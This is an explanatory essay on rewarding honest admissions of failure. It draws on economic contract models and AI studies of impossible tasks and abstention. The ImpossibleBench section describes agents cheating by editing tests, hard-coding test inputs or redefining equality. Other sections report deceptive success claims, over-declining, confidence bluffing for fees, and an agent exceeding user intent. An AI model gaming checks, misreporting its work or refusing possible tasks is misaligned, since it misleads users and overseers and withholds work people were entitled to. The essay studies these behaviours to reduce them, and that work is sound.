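The experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model always have some evidence to report, however weak. But sometimes an expert has none, either because he lacks the skill to find out or because nobody could have, and the honest answer is "I don't know". Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, model an evaluator who cannot tell which reason applies. They show that if the expert cares only about looking competent, the evaluator will never get him to admit ignorance just by checking his answers against the truth. She may succeed if she can also check whether the question was answerable.

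The working paper quotes Daryl Morey's account of a job interview at the consultancy McKinsey, where he was told he was not certain enough in his opinions for a firm that billed clients half a million dollars a year. The version Backus and Little published in 2020 is about politics, where even the best adviser may be unable to know whether a policy will work.

### The model

An evaluator asks an expert a question with two possible answers. Everyone knows that one of them is right with probability pω, which is at least one half. A share pθ of experts are good, and a share pδ of questions are solvable. A good expert finds the answer to a solvable question and learns nothing about an unsolvable one, so he always knows whether a question is solvable. A bad expert learns nothing about any question. Each expert knows whether he is good.

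An unsolvable question can still have an answer that becomes known later. For example, nobody can reliably predict who will win a very close election, but the vote count shows who won.

The expert names one of the two answers or says "I don't know". The evaluator makes a decision, may then learn more about the question, and finally estimates the probability that the expert is good. The expert's pay equals that probability. In the examples below, half of the experts are good, half of the questions are solvable, and the more likely answer is right 60% of the time.

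### A guess that cannot hurt

Suppose at first that every expert is honest and that the evaluator always learns the right answer afterwards. Out of 100 experts, 25 are good and have a solvable question, and they answer it correctly. The other 75 say "I don't know". Of these, 50 are bad and 25 are good experts with unsolvable questions, so an expert who admits ignorance has a one-in-three chance of being good. In general, this chance is

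pθ(1 − pδ) / (pθ(1 − pδ) + 1 − pθ).

Now let one of the 75 name the likelier answer instead. In 60% of cases he is right, and the evaluator takes him for one of the 25 who knew, which earns him 1. In the other 40% he is wrong, and she realises that he did not know. But an admission would have told her the same thing, so his standing is again one third. On average, the guess earns at least

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.73,

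more than twice as much as the admission. He does not need good odds, either. A guess with a 1% chance of being right would still earn slightly more than one third, because a wrong guess costs him nothing.

So in any equilibrium that conveys information, every expert names an answer, even if they don't know it. With these numbers, those who don't know pick the likelier answer two thirds of the time. The evaluator expects this, so a right answer impresses her less, but a guess still earns 0.47 on average.

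Her decisions are worse when the expert always names an answer than when the expert is honest. Suppose she chooses a number between 0 and 1 according to how likely each answer seems, and scores 1 minus the squared distance from the truth. She would average 0.76 with no expert and 0.82 with an honest one. An expert who always names an answer would raise her average only to 0.776, about a quarter of the gain from an honest one.

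### What a wrong guess reveals

This result depends on what the evaluator believes after a wrong guess. If every expert is honest, nobody guesses, so Bayes' rule does not determine what she should conclude when someone does. If she decides that he is certainly bad, the guess would earn only 0.6.

Backus and Little exclude this belief by considering only what they call Markov sequential equilibria. In these equilibria, experts whose choices have the same consequences must behave alike, and the evaluator's beliefs about unexpected behaviour must be consistent with this. Under an outcome check, a bad expert is in the same position as a good expert with an unsolvable question, because neither knows anything about the answer and their guesses are equally likely to succeed. Both therefore have the same incentive to guess, so the evaluator cannot conclude from a wrong guess that the expert is bad.

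Dropping the restriction would not make honesty an equilibrium in this example, since 0.6 is still more than one third. It would if 80% of experts were good, because an admission would then earn two thirds, which is more than 0.6. Backus and Little consider such an equilibrium fragile. If small influences unrelated to ability occasionally pushed experts into guessing, good and bad experts without an answer would guess wrong equally often, and the evaluator would have no grounds for her harsh belief. They concede that a slight difference in incentives between the two groups could justify that belief, but they want modelers to specify where the difference comes from.

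Evaluators in Meloso and colleagues' laboratory experiment were harsher than this theory allows. Real evaluators may be too, which would make admitting ignorance more attractive.

An outcome check can also work if the expert cares enough about the decision itself. Backus and Little calculate how much is enough in *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (2020). With the numbers used here, he must value a perfect decision at least 2.5 times as much as a perfect reputation, compared with about 4.2 times without any check.

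### Checking whether the question had an answer

Suppose the evaluator expects honesty and also learns whether the question was solvable. The table shows what she then believes about an expert who did not have the answer.

| What the expert does | The question was solvable | The question was unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| says "I don't know" | 0, because a good expert would have known | 0.5, as before |
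| guesses right | 1 | 0, because a good expert would have said so |
| guesses wrong | 0 | 0 |

The harsh beliefs are now legitimate, because good and bad experts without an answer no longer face the same prospects. A good one knows that the question is unsolvable, so he earns 0.5 by admitting ignorance and nothing by guessing. A bad one does not know which column of the table he is in. An admission earns him pθ if the question was unsolvable, or (1 − pδ)pθ on average. A guess pays only if the question was solvable and he is lucky, which gives pδpω. He is honest if

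(1 − pδ)pθ ≥ pδpω, or pδ ≤ pθ / (pθ + pω).

With pθ = 0.5 and pω = 0.6, full honesty requires that at most 45% of questions be solvable. If half are solvable, an admission earns 0.25 and a guess 0.30, so full honesty fails, but only slightly. As bad experts start to guess, right answers become less impressive, and once they guess one time in eight, a guess no longer earns more than an admission. Good experts still admit ignorance whenever they have no answer.

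Honesty is easier to sustain when more experts are good and when lucky guesses are rarer. If a guess had only a 10% chance of being right, as it might on a question with many possible answers, honesty could be sustained with up to 83% of questions solvable.

A solvability check can work without an outcome check if the expert cares at least slightly about the decision. The evaluator then takes any answer to a solvable question as a sign of knowledge, so the limit is stricter, pθ/(1 + pθ), or one third in the example. Above that limit, easier questions can lead to worse decisions. As the share of solvable questions rises from a third to a half, the evaluator's average score falls from 0.80 to 0.79, because the harm from extra guessing outweighs the benefit of extra knowledge.

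In most workplaces, only another expert can tell whether a question was answerable. Backus and Little compare this to economics journals, where referees mostly ask whether the data could have answered the question. They suggest that experts should manage other experts.

### Building tasks that nobody can do

Suppose the plugin hangs because of a fault in OpenCode, which the agent has no permission to edit. A test will show that the plugin still hangs, but not whether any agent could have fixed it. A trainer who created the obstacle on purpose knows that none could. She can mix such tasks with ordinary ones, label them as impossible, and reward the report "this cannot be done" when the task has that label.

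Impossible tasks also solve a problem with weak graders, which may miss most faults on ordinary tasks. A grader needs no skill to recognise a false success report on an impossible task because, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, any reported success must involve an unintended shortcut.

The trainer has to choose the reward for a correct claim of impossibility carefully. Suppose 30% of tasks are impossible, and an agent that cannot tell which ones they are solves 20% of the rest. If a correct claim and a success each get a reward of 1, the agent averages 0.30 by calling every task impossible and 0.14 by attempting every task. It will learn to give up, even though most of the tasks are possible. If the reward for a correct claim is 0.4 instead, giving up averages 0.12, so the agent does better to try.

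If an agent is rewarded for saying "This cannot be done", which describes the task, but not for saying "I could not do it", which describes its attempt, it gains nothing by being honest when it fails at a possible task. It may instead claim the task is impossible in the hope of a reward.

### How agents behave on impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible by changing their tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected value, so that a test required 3 where the correct result was 2. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told agents that the instructions took priority, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

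On SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with an altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of shorter programming problems with an altered value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a test's input and returned the output needed to pass, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

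The agents already had instructions to stop and explain any faulty test, but after each failed submission the system sent them the errors and had them continue. Zhong and colleagues then let them end the task by flagging it for a human. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little, so the agents apparently did not use the flag much as an excuse to give up. Like the status line in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the flag gave agents a recognised way to report failure.

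An agent that cheats on a coding task may still disclose the cheat when asked for a report. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave newer Claude models impossible versions of the shorter problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Ghosh asked the agent for a final report after each of 55 cheats, including some from runs with an added notice, and all 55 reports disclosed the cheat. In one, the agent wrote that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Before the request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the cheat in any of their 52 cases, mostly because they had written nothing to the user. These cheats were probably easier to report than a gap in a long review, because they were simple and the agents had just written them.

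Backus and Little's solvability check relies on good experts knowing when a question is unsolvable, but agents often don't know this. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that three strong models could complete, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that over 94% of a sample of 283 were impossible. Agents had to decide before starting whether each task was feasible. Those using GPT-5.5 wrongly chose to continue in 23.5% of cases, compared with 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. These rates need a matching measure of how often agents wrongly refuse possible tasks, since an agent that refused every task would score zero.

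### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training mentioned earlier, which rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete a task. Some coding tasks lacked network access or necessary hardware, or were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed an image that the user was asking about. It then compared how often GPT-5 and the older o3 misrepresented what they had done.

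| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle the agent cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, though the two models differ in many other ways and the tests closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 recognised 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3. Despite this training, GPT-5 also cheated on most of the altered SWE-bench tasks. On those tasks, the agent could make the tests pass by cheating, a tempting alternative to admitting failure that it does not have when an image is missing.

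The figures also depend on what counts as deception. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, a stricter definition reduced the measured deception rate on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

There is less evidence on false claims of impossibility. The clearest comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, whose small models learned to claim ignorance falsely when that answer earned a guaranteed reward. There are only hints of this in large models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking asked for confirmation unnecessarily, and its later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking adds a test for this habit. Rewards for admitting failure could plausibly encourage it, but so could other parts of training. A developer could measure the side effect by giving the agent possible and impossible versions of the same task and counting its mistakes on each.

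### Making wrong answers cost something

In Backus and Little's model, guessing is attractive because a wrong answer earns no less than saying "I don't know". A trainer who can commit to a scoring rule can make wrong answers earn less, without knowing whether the question was solvable.

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench. On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers select and tune them to do well on these benchmarks.

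They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer is right with probability p, it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers in a similar way.

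This is the claim-or-admit rule with a grader that catches every error. If the grader catches only 60% of errors, a penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 58% instead of 75%, and the penalty must rise to about 5.7 to restore the 75% threshold.

The scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The smaller version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined most of the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini does better. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and the GPT-5 model −0.04, although a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both.

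In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines to answer if the two answers differ. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered the accuracy of all four models they tried (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the method raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

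The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but still too few. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better to decline everything. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, not their training, so it does not show what a model would learn from such penalties. Arora and colleagues' maze experiment suggests that training can go wrong even under a sensible rule.

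Anthropic has adopted a version of the idea. Kalai and colleagues note that its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. They prefer this to plain accuracy but object that its 50% confidence threshold does not suit every question, because a mistake about an elevator's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. They also acknowledge a weakness in their own proposal. Users rarely say how confident an answer should be, so a model that behaves well when the question states a penalty may still guess when the question states none.

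Another drawback of the penalty for agents is that it treats all admissions alike. An agent that has traced the plugin's fault to OpenCode gets the same zero as one that gave up after a minute. And if t is 75%, an agent that has a 60% chance of repairing the plugin and cannot test its work does best to say that it doesn't know how. Labelled impossible tasks can help, because the trainer can give an extra reward for an admission that names the real obstacle and withhold it from an agent that quits a task it could have finished.

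## Paying for early bad news

When an agent admits failure at the end of a task, the user knows not to rely on the work. If it admits failure halfway through, the user can also avoid wasting the second half by cancelling the task, supplying whatever is missing or giving the job to someone else. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, found that what a firm has to pay for such early warnings depends on what it does with them.

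### A warning that costs nothing

In the model, a manager offers a worker a contract. The worker decides whether to work hard, but the manager cannot see his choice. He then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed. Hard work makes good prospects more likely but does not guarantee them. He reports the project's prospects to the manager, who may act on the report, and she pays him after they both see the result.

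The contract must meet four conditions. The worker must be willing to sign it. His pay can never fall below a set minimum, so the manager can withhold a bonus but cannot fine him. He must earn at least as much by reporting truthfully as by lying. If the manager wants him to work hard, doing so must raise his expected pay by at least enough to compensate him for the extra effort.

Suppose the manager cannot cancel the project. Her cheapest contract then pays a bonus for success, whatever the worker reports, so he has no reason to lie. She can still use his report. If a licence for a rival technology costs 1 and would be worth 4 after a failure, she should buy it whenever he puts the chance of failure above 25%. The project still runs to its end, and its result is as good evidence of his effort as it would have been without the warning, so she pays nothing extra for his honesty.

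If the manager cancels the project, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so she loses her only evidence of how hard the worker tried. Levitt and Snyder add that milder interventions, such as extra resources or even a well-timed phone call, can also make the result weaker evidence of his effort.

### What it costs to cancel

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose working lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4. Half the time the work goes well, and the project has a 90% chance of success. The other half, he runs into trouble, and the chance is 30%. If he idles, the project has no chance. Success raises the manager's payoff by 3 and failure lowers it by 2, so a project in trouble loses her 0.5 on average and she would like to cancel it.

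If she never cancels, a bonus of 0.67 is enough to get the worker to try. He succeeds 60% of the time when he tries, so he earns 0.40 on average, which just covers his cost.

If the manager wants to hear about trouble and cancel, she must pay the worker for admitting it at least what he would expect from keeping quiet, which is 30% of the bonus, or 0.20. But a worker who has done nothing can also claim to be in trouble and collect the 0.20. Working would leave him with nothing after his costs, so he idles. The manager can raise the bonus to get him working again, but that makes keeping quiet more tempting, so the payment for admitting trouble has to rise too. The cheapest way to get both effort and honesty is a bonus of 1.33 and a payment of 0.40, which doubles his average pay.

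| What the manager does | Bonus for success | Payment for admitting trouble | Worker's average pay | Manager's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never cancels | 0.67 | none | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| cancels, and takes his word | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| cancels, and asks for evidence that an idler can fake a quarter of the time | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| cancels, and asks for evidence that nobody can fake | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

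If the manager has to take the worker's word, she does better to let the losing projects run. Levitt and Snyder prove a more general version of this result. The manager always gains by cancelling projects that are almost hopeless, because a worker with almost no chance of a bonus will accept a small payment to give up. Cancelling projects that fall just short of breaking even saves almost nothing but still weakens the incentive to work, so she should promise to continue some of them. In the best contract, a worker who warns her earns less than one who succeeds but more than one who promises success and fails.

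The promise is hard to keep. Once the manager hears that a project will probably lose money, she wants to cancel it, and a worker who foresees this will ask for more or say nothing. If she cannot commit to the promise, she may do better not to seek warnings. She can avoid the problem by fixing the three payments and letting the worker decide when to stop. Levitt and Snyder show that he then stops exactly the projects that she would have promised to cancel.

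Evidence of work makes the warning much cheaper. In the last two rows of the table, the manager pays for an admission only if the worker can show what he tried. A worker who really ran into trouble can always do this. For the hanging plugin, the evidence might be a log of the failed startup and each attempted repair. If a worker who idled can never fake the evidence, the warning is free again.

A fine would also work if the manager could impose one. The manager could pay a bonus of 0.93 and charge a fine of 0.4 when a project fails after a good report. A worker in trouble would then lose nothing by admitting it, even without being paid to, an idler would earn nothing, and average pay would stay at 0.40. Labour contracts usually rule out such fines, but a trainer can give negative rewards.

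### How much to pay, and when

In *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018), a worker earns a wage while he investigates a project, dividing his time between searching for proof that it will work and proof that it won't. The manager fixes the rewards in advance but can fire him at any time. She should either pay nothing for bad news or pay the same for good and bad news, an amount equal to what he would earn by keeping his job. If she pays less than that for bad news, he puts off looking for it, and paying more wastes money. In some cases she should pay for bad news only when the project looks promising at the start, because she will then rarely have to pay.

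A payment for failure can also encourage a worker to take a worthwhile risk. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can idle, use a familiar method or try a new one in each of two periods. Suppose the familiar method works 70% of the time. The new one works 60% of the time at first, but 90% of the time once it has succeeded. Trying the new method and keeping it only if it works yields 1.42 successes on average, compared with 1.40 for the familiar one. A bonus for early success would still push the worker towards the familiar method, so Manso's contract pays no such bonus and instead rewards success in both periods.

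The contract may even pay for an early failure, if failure is better evidence than success that the worker tried something new. In this example, an early failure is 1.33 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, while two successes are only 1.10 times as likely. But a worker who idles is the most likely to fail, so the firm also has to raise the later reward to discourage idling. A coding agent faces a similar choice between suppressing the plugin's symptoms and looking for the cause. If it earns a reward for each test that passes along the way, it will probably learn to suppress symptoms.

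*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies whether a firm can learn from progress reports it cannot check. In the model, a project needs two breakthroughs, and only the worker sees the first. He can divert the project's money to himself. Under a simple deadline, a worker who still lacks the first breakthrough near the end has almost no chance of making both, so he stops trying and diverts the money.

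The firm does better if it asks the worker about his progress before that happens. Suppose that ten weeks remain, the project costs 3 a week, and a worker who diverts the money gains 1 a week. If he says he has made no breakthrough, the firm ends the project and pays him 10. He would have gained the same amount by lying and diverting the money, so he has no reason to lie, and the firm saves 20 of the 30 it would have spent.

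The best contract replaces this payment with probation. The firm keeps funding a worker who reports no progress, but it may cancel the project at any moment, and on average he gets another ten weeks. If he makes the first breakthrough before the firm cancels, he gets a full ten weeks to finish. He keeps working because probation leaves him a real chance of success, and a worker who already has the breakthrough reports it to escape the risk of cancellation. Green and Taylor also find that the firm gains by making progress reports slightly laborious to submit. The contract requires a firm that is willing to cancel at random. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, a sponsor who cannot commit to random cancellation grants more time after a late setback.

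Earlier warnings deserve higher payments. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies an expert who wants to stay employed and knows more than the firm about how much work a project needs. The best contract sets a deadline and offers payments that decline as it approaches. Early warnings from AI agents are also valuable because, as *AgentAbstain* points out, many of an agent's critical actions are irreversible, so an agent that recognises the problem too late cannot repair the damage by admitting it.

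### Training agents to stop

An AI agent has no wages to divert and need not dislike work, but it can still learn to idle because declining a task is much easier than solving it. The trainer pays no wages, so a reward of 1.33 costs her no more than one of 0.67. She must consider how the rewards compare with one another and what behavior they produce in training.

Like the manager, the trainer loses evidence when an agent stops, because she never sees whether it would have succeeded. But she can save a copy of its workspace at that point, have the agent continue from the copy several times and count the successes. Levitt and Snyder mention a similar remedy for firms, which is to let a small random share of the projects that look likely to fail continue and pay a very large bonus if they succeed. Few firms could afford this on a large scale, but a trainer needs only computing time.

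The simplest reward for stopping is a fixed one. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward, which the developer can adjust to control how often it stops. Models can be very sensitive to the size of such a reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they added a reward of 0.05 for declining to answer, the model declined 99.9% of the time and got nothing right. Without that reward, it answered 49.3% of the questions correctly.

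A likely cause is that training rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If seven attempts fail and one declines, the 0.05 reward for declining is the highest in the group, and rescaling makes it count as much as a full success would have. This must happen often early in training, when the model rarely finds the answer.

The collapse did not occur in models that first learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model. The table shows the results for these models.

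| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 on every question | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 0.8 on every question | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| adjusted to the model's ability on each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues measured how often an earlier version of the model, which never declined, got each question right. They then gave larger rewards for declining the questions that version usually got wrong. The reward for declining started at about 0.45 for a question the earlier version got right 5% of the time, 0.21 at 30% and 0.04 at 80%, so a model with a 30% chance of being right still had a higher expected reward if it answered. During training they lowered these rewards whenever the model declined more often than expected. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, this method produced almost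 the same share of wrong answers but four percentage points more right ones. The method is a rough substitute for letting the agent continue from a copy, and it requires a trainer who knows the right answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing in unanswerable questions without adding a reward for declining the answerable ones. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model without the preparation declined 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model with the preparation hardly changed, declining only 1.8%. The same mixture can teach one model to give up needlessly and leave another overconfident. The experiments used one small model and fairly short tasks, so larger agents may respond differently.

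### Training agents to ask

An agent that asks for help can often finish the task, so the user loses less than if it stopped. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to ask. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, such as how long a "quick" pit stop lasts. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing piece only if the question was about it.

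Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask for some of it. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

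An agent usually has to do some work before it knows what to ask. Claude's questions uncovered 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database and 11% when it didn't. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the worker likewise learns how likely he is to succeed only after he has chosen how hard to work. An agent rewarded for asking as early as possible would therefore fail to raise most of what users need to hear.

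Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being useful. At the end it also earned the share of gaps it had found. It earned nothing for completing tasks, but it completed more of them than before because every task required filling all the gaps. Its questions also became more accurate, so it did not improve just by asking more. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Each test used only 30 tasks, and the trainers could recognise useful questions because they had created the gaps.

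*SpeakRL* (2025) also rewards clarifying questions when users give vague instructions. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's, and its conversations were shorter.

Sometimes the agent needs help from a stronger model rather than more information. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model continually estimates its chance of success from signs of uncertainty in its own output and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In simulations, this worked well only when the estimates were accurate. Training such a model raises Levitt and Snyder's problem again. If it earns full credit when the stronger model succeeds, it will learn to hand over everything, so the trainer has to penalize each handover.

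Agents may also behave better if they can hand a task back to the user. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit their work after a failure raised their average success on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Letting OpenAI's models flag a task for a human reduced their cheating without any training, perhaps because they could stop instead of failing again.

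Some evidence suggests that rewards for admitting failure also help in ordinary use. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with such rewards and ran a monitor over its reasoning in a sample of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% for o3. These figures cover many kinds of deception, and the two models differ in other ways. An agent that is willing to admit failure may also still not stop when it should. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the model goes beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

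## Users who decide whether to delegate again

A trainer can reward an agent for admitting failure, but a user can mostly only choose whether to give the agent another task. *The Confidence Game*, by Raghu Arghal, Saswati Sarkar and Shirin Saeedi Bidokhti, models this choice. An agent states how confident it is about a task, a user decides whether to delegate it, and the result affects whether she trusts the agent next time.

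### A fee for every task

The game has two rounds. In each, the user has a task that is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.5 in effort, or pay the agent 0.1 to try. The agent succeeds at 85% of the tasks it finds easy and 15% of those it finds hard. Only the agent knows which kind it faces, and it reports either high or low confidence. Doing the task herself leaves the user with 0.5, so she should delegate only if she thinks the agent has more than a 60% chance of success.

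The agent has two hidden traits, ability and honesty. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one 20%. An honest agent always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. Either type earns the fee even if it fails. This resembles current practice, since many AI services charge by the amount of text they process, as Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar point out. The user sees a result only if she delegates, so if she does the task herself, she never learns whether the agent could have done it.

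### Why honest reports do not last

If the user believes that every agent reports honestly, she takes high confidence to mean that the task is easy. Since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she attributes any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep her trust even when the task fails. Arghal and colleagues prove that, for this reason, honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

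A user who understands this expects strategic agents to exaggerate. The table shows the chance of success she would assign to a confident report. It assumes that she expects strategic agents to claim high confidence on every task, and that she initially gives the agent a 50% chance of being able.

| Her initial belief that the agent is honest | First confident report | Next one, after a success | Next one, after a failure |
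|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | she never delegates | she never delegates |
| 50% | 62% | 68% | 45% |
| 90% | 79% | 81% | 62% |

With a cut-off of 60%, the first user does everything herself. The second delegates once and stops if the agent fails. The third keeps delegating after a failure because she still thinks the failure was quite likely bad luck.

### When reputation limits exaggeration

Only the second user gives a strategic agent a reason not to bluff. If it bluffs on a hard task, it earns today's fee but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the next fee. If it admits low confidence, it gives up today's fee but convinces her that it is honest, so she will trust its next confident report. Bluffing is the better choice unless the agent values the next fee at least 1.18 times as much as today's.

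A more patient agent bluffs some of the time. It can't bluff on every hard task, because honesty would then be the better choice. It can't always be honest either, because the user would again put failures down to bad luck and bluffing would carry no penalty. With the second user's beliefs, it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks, and making it more patient does not lower that rate.

The third user still trusts the agent after a failure, so the agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the second round. A good reputation can therefore make exaggeration safer, at least until repeated failures damage it. The game has only two rounds, so it leaves out that gradual damage.

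The game also assumes that a user who delegates always finds out whether the work succeeded. False success reports make that less likely, which makes it safer for the agent to exaggerate at the start of the next task. If the agent's final reports hid half of its failures from the second user, a bluff would cost it the next fee only 42.5% of the time. The agent would bluff on every hard task unless the next fee mattered 2.35 times as much to it as today's.

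Agents can also understate their confidence, but only in an odd equilibrium where the user delegates when reported confidence is low. Strategic agents then report low confidence on easy tasks to get the work, and high confidence on some hard tasks so that the user turns them down and never sees them fail. Because honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, this equilibrium can exist only if the user thinks strategic agents outnumber honest ones.

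### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told the model the rules, its true chance of success (either 85% or 15%), what the user believed about the agent, and how much today's fee counted relative to the next one. They also told it that it was strategic and highly able. They combined 25 sets of user beliefs with four levels of patience and, for each of the 100 combinations, asked for 20 reports on each kind of task.

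The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This bluffing rate was at least 50% in 75 of the 100 situations and reached 90% in one. The model almost never understated its confidence, reporting high confidence on 98% of easy tasks. Four other wordings of the prompt produced average bluffing rates of 62% to 86%.

The model would have earned more by bluffing more often. In situations where a strategic agent should, in theory, always bluff because today's fee counts for so much, it bluffed 72% of the time. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a confident report, when the true chance was 100%. When its reputation was secure enough to survive a failure, it estimated that it would earn less than half of a fee that was in fact guaranteed. It therefore became more cautious when the next fee mattered more, even though caution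 gained it nothing. A model that predicted its users' decisions more accurately would presumably exaggerate more.

A second experiment used real mathematics questions and did not tell the model its chance of being right. The model answered each question twice, once directly and once inside the game. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when it answered directly and by 0.192 in the game. Only part of this increase was exaggeration, since confidence rose by 0.035 while accuracy fell by 0.061. The researchers could not explain the drop in accuracy, which persisted when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

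The model's confidence reports also became less useful in the game. When asked directly, the model was on average 28.5 percentage points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but in the game the difference was only 13.9 points. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. It claimed complete certainty in more than half of its reports in the game.

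Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much users would lose from the bluffing in the first experiment. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Being more sceptical would reduce this loss, but 71% of it would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because she could no longer tell from a confident report whether a task is easy or hard. About two thirds of the loss comes from assuming that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, so the 68% is less certain than the measured bluffing rate.

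A higher share of able agents reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. When every agent is strategic, a trusting user is worse off than with no agent if fewer than 64% of agents are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain.

### What a prompted game can and cannot show

The prompt told the model to maximise its fees and said that a strategic agent's report need not match its true chance of success, but it did not tell the model to exaggerate. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can find that exaggerating raises its fees and act on it. It also shows that training a model to estimate its chances more accurately would not be enough to make its reports honest, because the model in the first experiment already had accurate information about its chances and still had a reason to exaggerate.

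The experiment does not show that training gives agents this aim. The researchers did not change the model's weights or reward its reports, and the model made only first-round choices, with no user responding. An agent without such instructions might report quite differently. The most direct risk is that a company could put similar instructions in a system prompt, the developer's standing text for a model, which users usually cannot see.

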